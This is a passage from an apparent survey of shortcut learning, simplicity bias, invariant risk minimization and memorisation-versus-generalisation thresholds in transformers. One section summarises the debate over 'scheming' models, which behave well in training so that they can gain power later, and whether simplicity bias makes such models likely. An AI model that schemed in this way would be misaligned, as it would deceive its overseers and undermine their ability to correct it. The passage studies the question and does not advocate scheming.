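They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which add up weighted features. When many settings of the weights fit all the training data, training tends towards the smallest weights, and memorising an example requires extra weight. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority of examples that contradict it, while a model that uses the noisy intended feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. The size of the weights therefore corresponds to description length in the formula. Giving the rare examples more importance in the loss doesn't help once the model can fit everything, because the solution with the smallest weights stays the same.

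Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to discard most of the examples that agreed with the shortcut. This reduces the number of exceptions to the intended rule but not to the shortcut. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, they kept 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on this subset had an error of 15.1% on its worst group, compared with over 60% for large models trained on all the data with extra weight on rare groups.

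To memorise an exception, a model also needs some way to recognise it. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a linear model whose inputs contained an intended feature, a stronger shortcut feature and random noise that was different for every example. They proved that the trained model gets every training example right with or without the noise, but on new inputs it follows the shortcut if there are enough noise features and the intended feature if there are none. This complicates the case for varying irrelevant features, because irrelevant variation made memorisation possible here, whereas extra colours apparently made it harder in the experiment by del Río and colleagues.

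Deep networks seem to store exceptions in a similar way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorisation of minority examples to a small portion of a network's neurons. Interfering with those neurons substantially reduced accuracy on the minority examples but barely affected accuracy on the majority.

### Using the differences between sources

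If a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does, collecting more data from the same sources won't remove the shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that uses the source of each example, which ordinary training discards, to look for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every source.

One of their examples has a quantity *Y* that depends on a cause *X*₁ and in turn affects a measurement *X*₂:

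*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²
*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in the first source and 20 in the second. Predicting *Y* from *X*₁ alone leaves errors with those variances. Adding *X*₂ reduces both to less than 1, so ordinary training relies heavily on *X*₂. That is a mistake if the measurement might work differently in a new source. A clue to this problem is that the best weight on *X*₂ changes from 0.91 in the first source to 0.95 in the second, while the best weight on *X*₁, when it is used alone, is 1 in both.

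Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a network into a part Φ that extracts features and a final classifier *w* that turns them into an answer. It chooses both to minimise the total error across sources, on the condition that *w* is the best possible classifier for those features in each source separately. This is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss whenever scaling the network's outputs up or down would reduce the error in some source.

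For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that about *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sources are enough for this, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With 100 input dimensions and 10 features, that is 100. The sources also have to differ in enough ways, and two random halves of one dataset don't count as different. Arjovsky and colleagues called the theorem pessimistic because two sources were often enough in their experiments. One of these experiments was the original coloured-digit task, which Marty and colleagues later adapted.

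### Too few sources for the number of misleading features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail when there are too few sources. In their linear model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every source, while *m* misleading features have one that varies by source. They assumed unlimited data from each source, so any failure must come from the number of sources. With more than *m* sources, under mild conditions, IRM finds the rule that uses only the stable features. With *m* or fewer, if the average feature values are linearly independent across sources, the solution with the lowest error always uses misleading features too.

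This happens because misleading features can cancel out each other's variation. Suppose each toy has a colour score and a size score, with the same amount of random noise in each. Cubes have these average scores, and balls have the same averages with a minus sign:

| Factory | Average colour score | Average size score | Colour + 2 × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 8 |

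Colour and size each have a different relationship with the label in factories A and B, but the combination in the last column has the same relationship in both. With only these two factories, it passes IRM's test even though it has nothing to do with shape. It fails once factory C is added, and no other combination of colour and size passes in all three. Ruling out two misleading features therefore requires three sources. A photograph can contain thousands of misleading features, but few datasets have that many distinct sources.

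For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that matches the intended one on nearly all the training data but uses the ordinary shortcut on inputs far from any training source. The IRM penalty is almost the same for both rules. If the misleading correlations are reversed in a new source, the constructed rule is wrong almost every time. This proves that such a rule exists, but not that training would find it. The rule has to specify the region around each training source, so its description may be long, and a learner biased toward short rules might avoid it. Their analysis doesn't account for description length.

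Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable relationship even in very simple cases, and can then do worse on new sources than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

In response, other researchers looked for methods that need fewer sources. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied a similar linear model with more varied noise and proved that both ordinary training and IRM can still fail unless there are more sources than misleading features. Each round of their own method uses a new group of sources and keeps only the combinations of features whose distribution, for a given label, matches across the group. A misleading combination that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in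 the next, so the number of sources needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, further reduced the number of sources needed. Their first method compares the average inputs from different sources and, as IRM does, needs one more source than there are misleading features. Their second also compares how the inputs vary around those averages. It needs only two sources, provided the misleading features vary by different amounts in each. When there are more than two possible labels, the averages for each label provide extra information, which Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023) used in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* to reduce the first method's requirement to about *m*/*k* + 1 sources for *m* misleading features and *k* labels.

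So a dataset with too few sources for one method may have enough for another, but whether it does depends on assumptions about the data. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues say a constant number of sources is also enough in their model, but they call the algorithm that achieves this extremely brittle. Real photographs don't follow a linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied their methods to features from already trained networks. The method based on averages consistently improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups.

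Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, drop the linear model. They assume only that some rule in the class has a reasonably low error on every source, and that the training sources are a random sample. Their learner picks the rule whose highest error on any training source is lowest. The number of training sources it needs depends on the size of the largest set of sources that the rules can split in every possible way, where each rule splits the set into sources on which it does well and sources on which it does badly. That size is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the class, and it can be much smaller if the sources are alike. Each source must still supply enough examples. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a bound in which the number of examples required per source falls as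 sources are added, but only down to a fixed minimum.

The guarantee from Dwork and colleagues, like the one for random examples, applies only to new sources from the same population. A shortcut that works on nearly all of those sources can still satisfy it.

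## Measurements of which rules networks find simple

The proofs and formulas assume a ranking of rules from simple to complex, but a real network doesn't come with one. Researchers have estimated the ranking by counting how often random weights produce each rule, and by training networks on data with two useful features to see which one they use. Both methods show that networks favour simple rules, but the two methods sometimes differ on which rules are simple.

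### Counting the rules that random weights produce

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same rule. The larger the share of possible settings that produce a rule, the more likely training is to find it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these shares by giving a small network random weights, recording the rule it computed, and repeating this up to ten billion times.

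The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a rule is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. The network can express almost all of them. If random weights were equally likely to produce any rule, ten billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. Instead, some rules appeared many times. The frequencies fit a formula in which the most common rule has a probability of about 1.1%, the second most common has half that probability, the third most common has a third of it, and so on.

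Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each rule's simplicity by writing its 128 answers in a row and applying Lempel–Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the row. A repetitive row needs only a small dictionary. They used compressibility as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the row, because no algorithm can compute that length in general. All the common rules were highly compressible.

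The frequencies also give each rule a description length specific to the network. A rule that random weights produce with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to specify, so the most common rule takes about 6.5 bits. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a learner drawing random weights until they fit the training data needs a number of examples roughly proportional to −log *p*, where *p* is the chance of drawing the intended rule.

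This experiment didn't show that the preference for compressible rules is why trained networks work on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested that by weakening the preference. Each unit in a network applies a fixed formula, its activation function, to the sum of its inputs. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used tanh, an S-shaped curve, because larger starting weights weaken a tanh network's preference for simple rules.

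These networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set. When the intended rule was simple, networks with a strong preference for simple rules did far better than networks with a weakened one. When the intended rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

Even with the weakened preference, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. But the number of rules doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so random weights still produced a complex rule nearly every time. In the networks with the strong preference, each extra bit roughly halved a rule's probability, which offset the doubling, so simple and complex rules came up about equally often overall.

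The strong preference also had a drawback, because the rule these networks learned most often was typically simpler than the intended one. That rule fit all 64 training inputs, so even half of all possible inputs were not enough to rule it out.

Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the rules that trained networks learned. They multiplied how often random weights produced rules of each complexity by the chance that rules of that complexity fit the training data. They saw similar patterns with handwritten digits and small photographs, but those systems were too large for the same calculation.

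### Why measures of complexity disagree

Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other measures of complexity. All of them correlated with frequency, but they don't rank rules in the same order. The table compares three such measures on rules with seven inputs. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if half are yes and half are no. Sensitivity is the share of single-input changes that flip the answer. The last column gives the number of conditions in the shortest formula of the form "yes if (this and this) or (that and that)".

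| Rule | Entropy | Sensitivity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes if all seven inputs are 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Copy the first input | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Yes if the number of 1s is even | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| A typical random list of answers | about 1 | about 0.5 | fewer than 64 |

Entropy can't distinguish copying one input from a random list. The other two measures rate the even-number rule as more complex than a random list, even though a two-state automaton can compute the rule and the shortest way to describe a random list is to give all 128 answers. Transformers struggle to extend the even-number rule to longer strings, so sensitivity may reflect how simple a rule is for transformers better than the number of states does. Some researchers instead measure this simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a language built from operations that suit transformers.

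Compressibility is also an incomplete measure of which rules a network finds simple. The small network generalised better on rules that random weights had produced than on truly random lists, even when both had the maximum Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the network's bias reflects regularities that the compression algorithm can't detect.

### Simple features that displace better ones

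Nobody can list every rule for classifying photographs, so other researchers build datasets with known features and check which ones a network uses. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why these datasets are partly artificial.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the labels. In one of its datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. Along each of the other 49, the labels alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict every label.

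After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of the numbers to see which ones mattered. Scrambling all 49 complex features made no difference to how well the networks separated the labels, while scrambling the simple one reduced them to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing. Similarly, when pictures joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

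In another dataset, the networks relied entirely on the simple feature even though the complex features were more reliable. Each complex feature could predict all of the labels, while the simple feature could predict only 95%, so about one training example in 20 contradicted it. The networks scored about 95% on test data but between 98% and nearly 100% on training data, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. An extensive search over training settings didn't change which feature they used.

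In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In their main synthetic experiments, both features had straight boundaries, so they would be equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias increased with depth. Networks without a nonlinear activation function were relatively unbiased.

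Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, in which the feature with the larger product of signal strength and separation has more influence. Separation is the distance from each label's average to the midpoint, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts 90% of labels has a separation of 1.28, and one that predicts 85% has 1.04. By this formula, the less reliable feature needs a signal only about 24% stronger to have more influence, but the formula doesn't give the size of the resulting bias.

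A feature in a picture can have a stronger signal because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds where the background also predicted the type of bird. Networks used the background more than its reliability justified. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and the background disagreed. So designers can sometimes weaken a shortcut by making it harder to extract, as well as by adding examples that contradict it.

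### Architecture and training as sources of the bias

In 2021 Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures with four parts, each taken from a different dataset and each enough on its own to predict the label. Every network with standard training used only the part showing a handwritten digit. The researchers wrote that changing the architecture did not affect this simplicity bias, but Teney's later work contradicts that claim.

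In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) again studied networks with random weights and varied the networks' design. Each network took two continuous inputs, so its rule could be drawn as a greyscale image. They measured a rule's complexity by how well its image compressed and how rapidly the brightness varied across it. Almost every random ReLU network computed a smooth, simple rule, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine activation functions, extra layers and larger weights made the rules much more complex. The number of units per layer had no effect.

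These differences carried over to trained networks. On a task where a digit and a band of colour both predicted the answer, networks whose design favoured low complexity learned the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate setting and fell as the design favoured more complex rules. On a complex rule about remainders after division, ReLU networks fitted all the training data but failed on new examples, while some networks with other activation functions succeeded. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps only if it roughly matches the intended rule.

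The same design choices affect transformers. Teney and colleagues generated text with untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The text was fairly repetitive, and how repetitive it was depended on the activation function.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an automatic search to find activation functions that favour a chosen feature. On pictures that combined digits with photographs, an ordinary ReLU network used only the digits. One of the new activation functions made the network rely more on the photographs, even though the training pictures contained no examples that distinguished the two features (the search for the activation function did use some). With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. In other tests, networks with the same measured complexity had different accuracies, so complexity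 only partly determines the rule a network learns.

The choice of optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that scales the adjustments to each weight separately. On artificial data, two-layer networks trained by gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while those trained with Adam learned a more complex one that was closer to optimal. Adam also did better on several datasets with misleading correlations. Adam is unlikely to be a general solution, because Shah and colleagues found the same extreme reliance on simple features with several optimisers.

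More recent work treats architecture and training as joint causes. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites evidence that random networks already have a significant part of the bias seen after training. It also cites cases that architecture can't fully explain, including one where wider networks did better with gradient training but not with random sampling. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small, as many training procedures are designed to do, already very strongly favors rules with short programs.

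### How pretraining changes the ranking

Pretraining can also change the ranking, because it can supply part of a rule's description in advance, as Marty and colleagues argue.

Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether RoBERTa, a language model, relies on grammatical or surface features. They built 20 tasks in which one feature of each kind predicted the label. For example, the label might match both whether the main verb ended in "-ing" and whether the sentence contained the word "the". After fine-tuning models on these tasks, they tested them on sentences where the two features predicted different labels. Models needed little pretraining to detect the grammatical features, but far more to rely on them. Versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the surface features. The public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, relied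 on the grammatical features with some regularity.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) measured how easily a small classifier could learn to detect each feature from a pretrained model's internal activity. When the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, the model needed fewer fine-tuning examples that distinguished the two. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. More recent experiments on language models apply a similar idea to values, using documents that describe those values to change what a model learns from later fine-tuning.

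Designers therefore need to rank rival rules using the network they intend to train, after the same pretraining. The learning curves used by Marty and colleagues can provide this ranking, but only for known features. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* offers a rougher check that doesn't require a list of features, which is to train a low-capacity network on the same data. If that network does well on a problem that has gone unsolved for decades, it has probably learned a shortcut. This check can reveal very simple rivals, but it doesn't rank the more complex ones.

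*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures depended on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequency. This measure would be easier to apply to ordinary images, but it still reduces a network's preferences to a single scale, and Teney and colleagues' results suggest that one scale is not enough.

### Simplicity arguments about an AI's goals

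Some researchers have used simplicity bias to predict what goals future AI systems will have. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether training could produce a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later. One argument that it could is that a huge range of long-term goals would give a model reason to behave well in training. Some of these goals are probably simpler than the intended one, so training might favour them. Extra training examples would not correct such a model if it gave the intended answer to all of them.

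Carlsmith doubts that simplicity makes much difference here. A capable model already represents concepts such as honesty and human wishes, so a goal only needs to point to one of them. Pointing to a slightly more complicated concept should take few extra bits. A schemer would also have to keep working out how good behaviour serves its goal, which takes extra computation.

Whether a few bits matter depends on how training works. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, which is negligible next to the size of a network with billions of weights. But if training resembles drawing weights at random, and each bit halves a rule's probability, a rule that is 20 bits simpler than another is about a million times as likely.

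Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They mainly disputed a related argument, that schemers are likely because far more goals lead to scheming than to the intended behaviour. They pointed out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks always fail on new data, since rules that fit the training data but fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that succeed. They also objected to the simplicity argument's assumption that a network has a separate component for its goal, which training can fill with whatever goal is simplest. In their view, a network's goals are patterns in its behaviour, and there may be no such component.

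Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. He argued that counting rules does predict failure on new data, but counting programs or weight settings doesn't, because many more of them correspond to a simple rule than to a complex one. The random-weight experiments support this argument, but they don't show that scheming is likely. That would require evidence that more weight settings produce schemers than produce models with the intended goal. Carlsmith's own counting argument is looser. He gives scheming a significant probability because so many goals could lead to it, but he doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely.

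Existing measurements of simplicity can't easily settle the dispute. Compressibility, sensitivity and the number of straight pieces in a boundary all describe how a network's outputs vary with its inputs. On every training input, a successful schemer would give the same outputs as a model with the intended goal, so the two would score as equally simple on any measure restricted to those inputs.

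## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks and examples

Researchers have had to measure how much variety a network needs before it learns the intended rule, because ranking rules by simplicity doesn't show this. They use small artificial settings, where they know the formulas for the intended rule and its main rival and can change the number of training tasks or examples while holding everything else fixed. In most of these experiments the rival is memorisation. Adding tasks doesn't rule out memorisation, because a network with enough capacity can memorise the new tasks too, but it makes the memorised solution longer to describe.

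### In-context linear regression

A transformer can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it with linear regression. Each task is a hidden weight vector *w*, a list of eight numbers that the network never sees (and which has nothing to do with the network's own weights). Training works as follows:

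1. Before training starts, the researchers draw a pool of *M* hidden vectors at random and fix it.
2. For each prompt, they pick one vector *w* from the pool and draw 16 new inputs. Each input *x* is also a list of eight numbers.
3. They compute each answer as *y* = *w*·*x* + noise. The product *w*·*x* multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25.
4. The network predicts each answer from its input and the pairs before it, and the optimiser reduces the squared error.

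The inputs and the noise are new every time, so memorising whole prompts is no use. Memorising the pool is. A network that does so can check how well each stored vector explains the pairs so far, then average the vectors with most of the weight on those that fit best:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *pᵢwᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is proportional to exp(−*Eᵢ* / 2σ²)

Here *Eᵢ* is the total squared error of the stored vector *wᵢ* on the pairs in the prompt, and the *pᵢ* add up to 1. The rival solution, ridge regression, ignores the pool and works for any hidden vector:

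*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

The rows of *X* are the inputs so far, *y* lists their answers, and *I* is the identity matrix. The σ²*I* term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero so that it doesn't follow the noise too closely.

With one number instead of eight, ridge regression divides the sum of *x* × *y* by the sum of *x*² plus σ². Suppose the pool contains only −1 and 0.5, and the prompt shows the inputs 1 and 2 with answers that happen to have no noise:

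| Hidden number | Answers in the prompt | Estimate by recall | Estimate by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (in the pool) | 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 (new) | 1.5 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.43 |

On average, no method does better than recall on tasks from the pool or better than ridge regression on new tasks. The designers want the network to learn ridge regression, but recall has the lower training loss for any finite pool.

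### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained networks on pools of up to 2²⁰ tasks (about a million) and tested them on new hidden vectors. In the main runs, every network saw 128 million prompts, regardless of pool size. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks' errors closely matched those of recall, so they did well on the pool and badly on new tasks. With larger pools, they behaved more like ridge regression.

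Recall also improves on new tasks as the pool fills up, since some stored vector will be close to the new one, but the networks improved much faster. On new tasks halfway between pairs of pool tasks, networks trained on 32 tasks did as badly as recall. Networks trained on 1,024 tasks beat recall but not ridge regression, and those trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression, while recall was still much worse.

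The task-diversity threshold is the number of distinct training tasks above which a network stops recalling the training tasks and solves new ones. Because accuracy changed gradually, Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by adding training prompts without adding tasks. The extra prompts moved networks away from ridge regression when the pool had 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks (1,024 to 16,384). With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, the extra prompts moved networks towards ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was the same with larger batches as with longer training. Below it, more prompts from the same tasks made the networks worse at new tasks, much as extra data with only eight colours did in del Río and colleagues' experiment.

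The threshold roughly doubled whenever the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ with 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the range of possible tasks, which expands exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the networks less accurate.

### Capacity or learning speed

Some evidence suggests that a network learns the general method once the pool of training tasks no longer fits in its weights. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers to it or widening it raised the threshold. But widening the main network did not change its threshold. A network that can't fit the pool might also store a blurred version of it, so Raventós and colleagues calculated how well recalling a blurred pool would work on new tasks. Even with the best amount of blurring,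 it did worse than the trained networks.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a case where a network's capacity doesn't limit memorisation. In their classification task, each of *K* random items has a random yes-or-no label, and a prompt shows 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The network can either remember the label from training or find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label, which also works for unfamiliar items. A one-layer transformer memorised when *K* was well below about 10,000 and copied when *K* was well above it.

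In their account, separate parts of the network learn the two solutions at the same time. Learning to copy takes the same time whatever the pool size, but the time needed to memorise *K* items grows as about *K*^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. Whichever solution is learned first removes most of the error, so training has little left to correct and the other solution nearly stops developing. In separate tests, the part that memorises could handle 50,000 items, so it had not reached its capacity at the threshold.

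This account also predicts how the threshold depends on prompt length. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to the prompt length *N*, while the time needed to memorise grows as *K*^0.7. For copying to be learned first, *K*^0.7 must grow in proportion to *N*, so the threshold should grow as *N*^(1/0.7), or about *N*^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41.

Near the threshold, chance affects whether a network learns to copy. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on how strongly the random starting weights favour matching items. In about 250 runs with different random seeds, networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did, with few in between. A designer therefore can't predict from the pool size alone which solution a single run will reach.

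The balance of labels in the prompts also mattered. Random prompts rarely contain equal numbers of the two labels, and the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct. Learning this regularity pushes the network towards copying. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every prompt to contain exactly 50 of each label, the threshold rose greatly and many more runs failed to generalise.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

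Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same change with a version of the trade-off between description length and errors. They studied linear regression, a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and a task of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. Their formula gives the odds that a network uses recall instead of the general method:

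log odds of recall = γ × *N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *C*

*N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower recall's average loss is on the training tasks, and *C* is the extra complexity of recall. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code for each solution together with any data it needs, such as the stored pool, and raised the compressed size to a power β. They chose α, β and γ to fit the behaviour of trained networks in each setting.

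As in that trade-off, the simpler method wins while *N* is small and the better-fitting one can overtake it later, so a network may generalise for a while and then stop. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

*N** = (*C* / (γ × Δ*L*))^(1/(1−α))

This resembles the formula Marty and colleagues used for the dataset size at which one rule replaces another, with an exponent because networks respond to accumulating evidence more slowly than an ideal learner. Adding tasks raises *C* because recall requires storing more. It also lowers Δ*L* because the two solutions give more similar answers when the pool is dense. So *N** grows faster than the number of tasks. Networks trained on urns followed this pattern, though the switch came later than predicted with the two largest pools. The last of those runs, with 512 urns, continued for 10 million steps.

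The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including for combinations of pool size and training time that the researchers had left out of the fit. But its measure of complexity is rough. In three of the classification settings, it failed to predict that networks would memorise small pools, until the researchers multiplied the general method's code size by five. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula could match this only with a smaller penalty for complexity.

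### Loss of generalisation with longer training

Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. They also found that training their smaller network four times as long did not move its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the first claim because it considers only the distance to ridge regression. Their relative measure is 0 if a network's answers match ridge regression and 1 if they match recall. In regression with pools of 256 and 512 tasks, networks still generalised after 100,000 steps, but the measure drifted towards recall throughout training. This happened because the networks were getting closer to both solutions but approaching recall faster.

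With 64 tasks, the network moved closer to ridge regression at first and then away from it. Wurgaft and colleagues think networks trained on larger pools would probably reach the same turning point, perhaps after very long training. They did not observe this for pools as large as those in the original experiment. Their largest pool had 4,096 tasks, and they also used less noise and different prompt lengths than that experiment did. In some runs with a constant learning rate, the drift away from ridge regression levelled off well before the network reached full recall.

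Still, the dispute matters to anyone relying on a threshold, because a pool that was large enough for one training run may be too small for a longer one. The training loss does not reveal the problem, since it keeps improving as the network returns to recall. Designers would have to test on new tasks throughout training and stop before the switch, or enlarge the pool whenever they train for longer. A large enough pool might delay the switch indefinitely, because *N** goes to infinity as Δ*L* approaches zero.

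Generalisation can also fade when weight decay differs between layers. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying faded when weight decay was much stronger on the attention layer, which does the copying, than on the layers that memorise. The network continued to memorise very slowly after it had learned to copy. Once memorisation was nearly complete, copying no longer reduced the loss by much, so weight decay shrank the weights that did the copying.

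### Separate thresholds for speed and capacity

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that speed and capacity both matter, at different pool sizes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a pool of Markov chains, each with ten states and its own probabilities for which state comes next. A network can generalise by looking up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence, or recall by identifying the chain and using its stored probabilities. The researchers found the internal summary that identifies the chain. When they moved it from one sequence to another, the network predicted the second sequence using the probabilities of the first sequence's chain.

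Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned recall without learning the general method. Those trained on between about 94 and 7,000 chains generalised at first and later switched to recall. Gibson and colleagues expect that networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains would never switch.

Learning speed sets the lower threshold. Making the network learn the general method more slowly, without changing what it could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold. The trade-off between complexity and fit that Wurgaft and colleagues describe can't easily explain the doubling on its own, because slowing the general method changes neither its complexity nor its fit.

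The evidence that capacity sets the upper threshold is less direct. The period of generalisation lasted longer with more chains, roughly in proportion to 1 / (7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains. By this formula, the period is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, and it becomes infinite at 7,000. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that a network will never stop generalising, but the share of chains that networks had memorised gave a similar estimate.

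If other tasks behave like this one, a network trained on a pool slightly above the lower threshold would pass a test on new tasks early in training but fail it later. Lasting generalisation would require a pool above the upper threshold, which in this experiment was about 75 times the lower one.

### Exact theory for simplified transformers

Theorists can calculate the errors of a simplified transformer directly. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyses a transformer that keeps the pairwise comparisons between parts of the prompt but omits the normalisation steps and the fully connected layers. With *d*-dimensional inputs, its prediction depends on about *d*² adjustable numbers, and an explicit formula gives their trained values. In the theory, *d* grows without limit, the pool of training tasks and the prompt length grow in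 proportion to *d*, and the number of training prompts grows in proportion to *d*².

In this limit, the model shifts from memorising to generalising as the pool grows relative to *d*. This fits the roughly proportional growth that Raventós and colleagues measured. The theory also predicts double descent, in which the error on new tasks falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the number of training prompts increases.

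In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) extended the theory to nonlinear tasks, in which the answer is a fixed curve applied to *w*·*x*. They compared a model that transforms its inputs in a fixed nonlinear way before attention with one that applies attention first and then learns the curve. They derived formulas for the errors on pool tasks and new tasks using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but the formulas closely matched numerical experiments.

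The model that learns the curve typically needed fewer training prompts, but the model with the fixed transformation could do better on pool tasks if the pool was small and training prompts were plentiful. To capture a part of the curve with degree *k*, the model with the fixed transformation needs on the order of *d*^*k* examples in each prompt, while the model that learns the curve needs on the order of *d*. For a cubic part in 100 dimensions, that is roughly a million examples versus a hundred, ignoring constant factors.

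In these formulas, the trained weights of the model that learns the curve depend on the pool only through an average over all its tasks, plus random noise. The model can therefore learn which directions are common in the pool but can't store individual tasks, so it memorises in a much weaker sense than a full transformer does. This may be why the theory predicts the change at about *d* tasks, while the main network in the original regression experiment needed more than 16,000 for inputs of only eight numbers.

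### Delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic

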